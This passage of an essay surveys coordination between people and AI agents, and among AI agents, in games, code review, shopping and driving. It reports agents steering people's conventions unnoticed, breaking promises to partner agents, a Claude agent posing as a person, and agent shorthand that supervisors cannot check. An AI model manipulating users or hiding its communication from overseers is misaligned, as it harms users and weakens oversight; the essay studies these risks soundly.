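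The effect on opening conventions looks smaller. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. A single lasting shift would also cause a brief spike in the rate, so this does not show that players went back to their old moves. But the main families of openings stayed the same, and earlier changes, such as those during the experiments of the 1930s, were larger. Beheim notes that programs trained without human games had converged on many openings people already used, so people had less to change.

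Go is competitive, and players adopt a program's moves because those moves win games. This is good evidence that people learn from an AI, but it doesn't show that they would adopt an arbitrary convention to work with one.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could exchange messages with their partner in every round. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and 40 per cent of people used it. Nobody appeared to use it with the AI, and 40 per cent cooperated with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15 per cent with a human partner. A designer who relied on recordings of people playing each other would expect people to retaliate against the agent, but they rarely would.

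People can also come to match an AI's predictions about them. In one experiment from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants chose whether to take one box or two, while an AI appeared to predict their choice. When the AI always predicted two boxes, the share of participants who took one box fell over the five rounds, which made the prediction look more accurate. When it always predicted one box, behaviour didn't change significantly.

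Adaptation sometimes fails even when both sides are capable of it. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played 50 rounds of a describing and matching game with either another person or GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed. Pairs of people formed conventions, as did pairs of GPT-5 copies, but mixed pairs had trouble. The participants did not know whether their partner was human, so reluctance to cooperate with a known machine can't explain the result.

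Researchers have studied mutual adaptation between people and machines since at least 2005, according to *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025). But *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, found only seven works in which both sides adapted to each other. Almost none of the research it covered tested whether continued adaptation made the team better over time.

### Meeting the agent halfway

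If people adapt quickly, the designer needs to know less about them. In a ten-round matching game, an agent that always picks A scores at least 9 with anyone who copies its last pick, even if the designer has never recorded a human game. This favours general methods, because people's adjustments reduce the need for human data. It also favours agents with simple, consistent habits, because people can't adapt to an agent they can't predict.

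However, the score leaves out people's effort. A team may do equally well whether the agent has learned a person's habits or the person has spent a week learning the agent's. If older users adapt more slowly, as older Go players seem to have done, an agent that relies on users adapting to it will serve them worse. A trial that records scores separately for each session would show how much of a team's success depends on people learning the agent, and who finds that difficult.

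### Which influence is acceptable?

Leading people to a better convention benefits everyone when both players want exactly what the score measures, but scores usually leave something out. Suppose the designer still values a match on A at 1 and a match on B at 0.8, while people value a match on A at 0.6 and a match on B at 0.8. Once 90 per cent of people have adapted, deploying A instead of B raises the designer's score from 0.72 to 0.90 but lowers people's average benefit from 0.72 to 0.54.

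This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that tries several agents for a few months each and keeps the one with the highest score will end up with A. In Yu and colleagues' kitchen, people who like making tomato soup might give up if the agent never helped them with it, and the team's score would rise.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to get a good score. Learning means doing well with the population as it is, and steering means moving the population towards behaviour that gives a better score. In the example, A's score of 0.90 consists of 0.30 from learning and 0.60 from steering, while B's score of 0.72 consists of 0.56 from learning and 0.16 from steering.

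A designer could reward only learning, which would favour B. This removes the incentive to steer, but the agent still influences people. Deploying B increases the share of people who play B from 70 to 90 per cent, and those who used to play A have to change or lose out. Any agent that enough people use will strengthen some convention, so a ban on all influence would exclude every agent.

Loftin and colleagues' work suggests judging the agent by its partner's payoff instead. Their measure, altruistic regret, is what the partner would get in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner, minus what the partner actually gets. This limits how far the agent can succeed at its partner's expense, but only loosely. In the example, matching on A is an efficient equilibrium because the designer's side would lose by moving to B. An agent that steers people to A therefore has no altruistic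 regret, even though people would rather match on B.

Their training method protects partners better than the measure requires. When the agent stops imitating and commits to a strategy, it has to choose one that lets the partner earn about as much as the partner did during imitation. If the agent had been matching people on B, it could not then push them to A. But the method needs recordings that include what each player wanted, and records of real behaviour rarely include this.

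Influence is also easier to accept if people know about it. Almost nobody in Yakura and colleagues' experiment noticed that the chatbot had changed their choice of words. An agent could announce which convention it will follow and let people decide whether to go along. This might reduce performance only slightly, since *Playing Against the Machine* found that a single exchange of messages raised cooperation with an AI. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering to the power of the company that does it, and an announcement does not remove that power. If one company's cars are at every junction, other drivers have little choice but to adopt the cars' convention.

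## What if the partners are mostly other AI systems?

If one company's self-driving cars are common, they will often meet each other, and training on human driving may have prepared them badly for that. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two Waymo cars meeting at a narrow passage. Both hesitate, each trying to let the other through. The same caution works well with human drivers, who tend to go ahead.

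The difference can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the self-driving car gives way 95 per cent of the time and people 10 per cent, and that two drivers pass smoothly if exactly one of them gives way. The car and a person then pass smoothly in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86 per cent of meetings, but two of the cars do so in only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 per cent.

If agents mostly meet other AI systems, recorded human play describes the wrong partners. This is an objection to choosing people as the target, but not to fixing a partner distribution. A designer could sample AI partners instead, though they may have to start again whenever a developer releases a new model.

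### How often do AI agents meet each other?

The best counts come from software development. Programmers and AI agents propose code changes on GitHub as pull requests, which others can review. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests that AI agents wrote between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. An AI had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8 per cent. The number reviewed per quarter rose from under 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to around 80,000 in the third.

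In most of these reviews (208,145 cases), the same product wrote and reviewed the code. This is closer to self-play than to coordination with strangers, and the developer can test that pairing before release. A different product reviewed the code in 45,269 cases, or 1.6 per cent of the total. The mix varies by agent. GitHub's Copilot did nearly all the AI reviews of its own code, while other companies' products did almost all the AI reviews of code by Claude Code.

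The share looks much larger in popular projects, where *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents alone had reviewed 59 per cent of the agent-written pull requests that received any review, or about 23 per cent of all agent-written pull requests. Both studies can miss some activity. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb discarded 38 per cent of their candidate pull requests because they lacked firm evidence that an AI wrote them, and people may read code without leaving a comment.

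AI agents are much rarer in online shopping, and estimates of their share differ widely. *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Black Friday article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports data from the fraud-prevention company Forter showing that AI agents made 0.4 per cent of online retail transactions, after their orders rose 16-fold over 90 days. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts the agents' share at one order in 6,150, about 25 times lower. Forter's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other, because the average AI order was worth more than twice an ordinary one, yet AI orders made up only 0.2 per cent of sales by value.

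None of these figures measures how often a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent. More than 80 per cent of the AI orders in Forter's data went through shops' ordinary web pages. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91 per cent annual rise in AI traffic to US retail sites, but that is a count of visits. Companies are preparing for agents to deal directly with each other. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) describes a payment service for such dealings, though its launch is little evidence of how much anyone uses it.

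There seems to be no public count of how often self-driving cars meet each other on the road. Such a count could mislead if it were given as a share of all meetings between cars. If 10 per cent of cars drive themselves and cars meet at random, only 1 per cent of all meetings are between two self-driving cars, but 10 per cent of each self-driving car's meetings are with another self-driving car. The designer of a self-driving car needs the second figure.

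### Choosing for a mixed population

Suppose that an agent tuned to people scores 0.8 with people and 0.3 with AIs, while an agent tuned to AIs scores 0.4 with people and 0.9 with AIs. If a share p of partners are AIs, their average scores are

0.8(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.8 − 0.5p for the agent tuned to people, and

0.4(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.4 + 0.5p for the agent tuned to AIs.

They tie when p is 0.4. The last column adds an agent that always knows which kind of partner it has and behaves accordingly.

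| Share of partners that are AIs | Tuned to people | Tuned to AIs | Can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With these scores, an agent that serves a shop's customers should clearly target human compatibility, since less than 1% of orders come from AIs. An agent that writes code for popular projects might already be past the point where the two targets tie, because AIs do most of the reviewing there.

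New models change the share of AI partners at which the two agents tie. If the next generation of AIs has different habits and the agent tuned to the old ones scores only 0.6 with the new ones, the agent tuned to people is the better choice until AIs make up 57 per cent of partners. But AI partners are much easier to sample than people, because a designer can run the actual partner thousands of times instead of using a proxy. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) and *BazaarBench* (2026) provide simulated markets for this kind of test, the second with more than 80 agents trading at once. A sample of AIs can therefore be more accurate than a sample of people, but it goes out of date sooner.

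The agent in the last column needs a reliable way to identify its partner. The two specialised agents tie when 40 per cent of partners are AIs, so it should treat a partner as an AI only if the probability of that exceeds 40 per cent. Suppose that 10 per cent of partners are AIs and that a test classifies both kinds correctly 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 partners, the test flags 8 of the 10 AIs and 18 of the 90 people. A flagged partner is an AI with probability 8/26, or 31 per cent, so the agent should ignore the test. At 90 per cent accuracy, the probability rises to 50 per cent and the test becomes useful.

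Asking partners to identify themselves may not work either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that companies may assume, when building and testing agents, that the other party is a person, and that this assumption is becoming less reliable. A company can offer separate entrances for people and agents, but it can't force an agent to use the right one. Capable agents are also getting better at passing tests meant to keep programs out, such as CAPTCHAs.

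### How language models coordinate with each other

Hayler and colleagues gave language models written descriptions of nine small coordination games and told them to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. One game was the cat-and-dog game from the off-belief learning research, in which strangers do best if Alice removes the barrier, which guarantees a score of 5, instead of signalling to Bob with the lamp.

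Copies of GPT-5.2 playing together averaged a score of 4.50, and 9 per cent of their games ended with a score of zero or less. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and failed in 53 per cent of games. Both models failed often in seven of the nine games. When Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob, Gemini used the lit lamp to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each explained its choice as the natural one.

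Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the barrier about 75 per cent of the time, but once told this, it did so about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it switched on the lamp, whichever animal it saw, so its signal carried no information about the animal.

The same game shows how quickly the partner distribution can change. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier at most 11 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so in 0 to 74 per cent of games, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it. A designer who sampled one version at one setting could badly misjudge how a different version, or the same version at a different setting, would behave.

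Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play the games, each in a single attempt, and these programs coordinated poorly with programs from other runs. Chirra and colleagues later succeeded with pairs of programs from different companies' models, which suggests that better models and a chance to test their work remove much of this problem. But *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that coordination did not improve steadily with model size within two families of models. Tasks that one agent could start and another finish later were easier than tasks that required both to act at the same moment.

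Agents may also fail to engage with each other at all. *Superminds Test* (2026) posted 50 counting tasks in an online society of AI agents, where a reply only had to give the next number. Thirty-five posts got no reply. The other 15 got 17 comments, six of which continued the count correctly.

A small market went much better. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave each of 69 employees $100 and a Claude agent to buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted. The agents then haggled in a chat channel without consulting the employees, using ordinary language and no set negotiating procedure. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

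Buyers and sellers both gain from a deal but want different prices, so the market is not a common-payoff game. In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. All the agents were Claude models, so the experiment shows that Claude models can trade successfully with each other but doesn't test trade with models from other companies.

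### Could one set of conventions serve both?

Language models learn from human writing, so they may follow human conventions with each other. If so, an agent tuned to people would lose less with AI partners. In the example above, raising its score with AIs from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the share of AI partners at which the two agents tie from 40 to 67 per cent.

Some good evidence supports this. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on a game in which one player shows a card from their own hand to point to a card in the other player's hand. The models did about as well as people when they chose each move themselves, and they used the same strategies, including hints that share no feature with the target card and rely on the guesser's reasoning. In Anthropic's market, one agent apologised for a slow reply, saying life had been busy since it moved into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude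 was playing the part of a person online.

Shopping agents also have to use human conventions when they order through web pages designed for people. A shop that can serve a person can therefore often serve an agent without special preparation.

But familiarity with human culture can suggest several answers when both partners need to pick the same one. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, two players had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the rest, and a big red arrow pointed to a different one. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while all six written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow. Either choice makes sense to a person, but a pair that splits between them fails. Some programs used alphabetical order to settle on a code, which can fail if the partners read the rules in different languages, since "cat" comes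 before "dog" in English but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

The mixed pairs of people and GPT-5 had trouble forming conventions even though GPT-5 had also learned from human writing, which is further evidence against a single target. A shared background probably makes one target more practical, but a designer would still have to test the agent with both people and AI systems.

### Agreeing on a protocol

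AI developers can also agree on a protocol, a set of rules for how their agents will interact. Two self-driving cars at a narrow passage could exchange serial numbers and let the lower number go first. In the matching game, a rule that everyone picks A gives a perfect score without any learning. Zero-shot coordination excludes such agreements by definition, but real companies can make them. People have traffic laws and published Hanabi conventions, but no one can change everybody's habits overnight, the way a company can update its agents.

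Developers have quickly adopted some shared standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, gives agents a common way to use outside tools such as databases. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found about 4,900 of these tools in January 2025 and about 177,000 in February 2026. But MCP connects agents to tools, and two agents need more than that to cooperate. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival companies are working together on protocols for agents to communicate. In commerce, PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) describes many competing protocols and predicts that no single one will win.

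A common message format does not ensure cooperation either. A protocol can specify how one agent promises another to leave a file alone, but it can't ensure that the agent keeps the promise. *CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs of coding agents and found that letting them talk did not improve their coordination. The agents failed to pass on important information, broke promises, and misjudged what their partners were doing.

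Hayler and colleagues proposed a short list of principles, looser than a protocol, that developers could all put in their agents' instructions. The main principle was to avoid any signal that the agent could replace with an equivalent one. They tested the list in the game with the cat and the dog, using all pairings of four models from different companies. Without the principles, average scores ranged from −1 to 7 across pairings. With them, every pair scored 5 in every game.

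The principles also made some results worse. In a ten-round version, partners could try out a code and keep it if it worked. Without the principles, copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96. With them, both took the safe option every time and scored 50. In a game where two players had to cross a fragile bridge one at a time, the principles stopped Grok from breaking the bridge, but the two copies more often stood waiting for each other, like the Waymo cars.

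A good protocol would strengthen the case for learning from people. If cooperating AIs identify themselves and follow agreed rules, the agent needs learned conventions mainly for people and undeclared AIs. An AI that passes itself off as a human customer has to follow at least some of a customer's habits. The designer could then train on human play, test with a sample of undeclared AIs, and rely on the protocol for the other AIs. This works only for AIs that use the protocol. In Forter's data, most shopping agents used ordinary web pages even though OpenAI and Google were promoting protocols for agent shopping.

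### Keeping the agents understandable

Even if AIs do most of the work together, people may have to check it. Suppose agents score 0.8 per task in plain language and 0.9 in a shorthand that only they understand. Five per cent of tasks contain a mistake that loses 5 points unless a supervisor catches it. If supervisors catch 80 per cent of mistakes in plain language, the average loss is 0.05 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.05, leaving 0.75. If they catch only 20 per cent in the shorthand, the average loss is 0.20, leaving 0.70, so the shorthand gives a worse result overall despite its higher task score.

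Human compatibility in this sense differs from scoring well with human partners, because the supervisor may never take part in the task. An agent could play Hanabi exactly as an expert would and still be impossible for a newcomer to supervise. The designer would have to measure separately how well supervisors understand the agents, for example by asking supervisors to predict the agents' next actions or to find mistakes planted in a record of the agents' work.

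Plain language may not be enough. The agents in Anthropic's market wrote in ordinary English, but participants with the weaker model did not notice that they were getting worse deals. They rated those deals as fair as the others (4.06 compared with 4.05). Twenty-eight people had the weaker model in one mixed market and the stronger model in the other, and 11 of them preferred the results they got with the weaker one. Participants could easily understand each deal by itself, but none of them could make the comparison that would have shown the disadvantage.

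### Conventions that AIs develop themselves

Agents that start with human conventions may not keep them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a language model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and losing 50 if not. It had a record of only its last five games and wasn't told it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also agreed on a letter.

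The groups also favoured some letters for reasons that tests of single agents did not reveal. In a version with only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time in their first game, but groups usually settled on M. The preference appeared after a few mismatches. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match its partner both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, also failing both times, chose Q next in only 45 per cent. Differences like this grew as the agents kept meeting.

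Critics objected that it is trivial for a model to repeat a letter that has just worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that this objection leaves out the group preference and the tipping points. To find the tipping points, Ashery and colleagues took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the rival one. The added agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group to convert the rest, depending on the model and the letter. A developer could in principle use such agents to hold a group to a human convention, but a small number would be enough only if the model was already biased towards that convention. The models tested are now old, and no group mixed different models.

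Agents outside the laboratory have since behaved similarly. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied AI agents that left notes for each other on a small public wiki. Most were active for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. They copied wording roughly in proportion to how often they saw it, so "R4" and "#4" competed as names for the fourth round of a task. When the page an agent was editing and the wiki's most recent edits favoured different forms, the agent followed the page 72 per cent of the time. Each page therefore developed its own fairly consistent conventions.

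Agents copied less where they already had habits. Those that had seen only "#4" on a page still wrote "R4" 5 per cent of the time, but those that had seen only "confirmed" wrote it in capitals 14 per cent of the time. This suggests that conventions learned in training partly resist drift, while the first few uses of a term invented for a new task can determine how agents use it later. A person who joins later could read most of the notes but might not understand the invented terms.

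This kind of drift is hard to catch before release. The wiki's conventions were stored on its pages, and the letter preferences in Ashery and colleagues' groups appeared only after agents had interacted. A designer who wants agents to stay compatible with people would have to run them in groups for a long time, then measure how well people who had not seen the earlier exchanges could join in.
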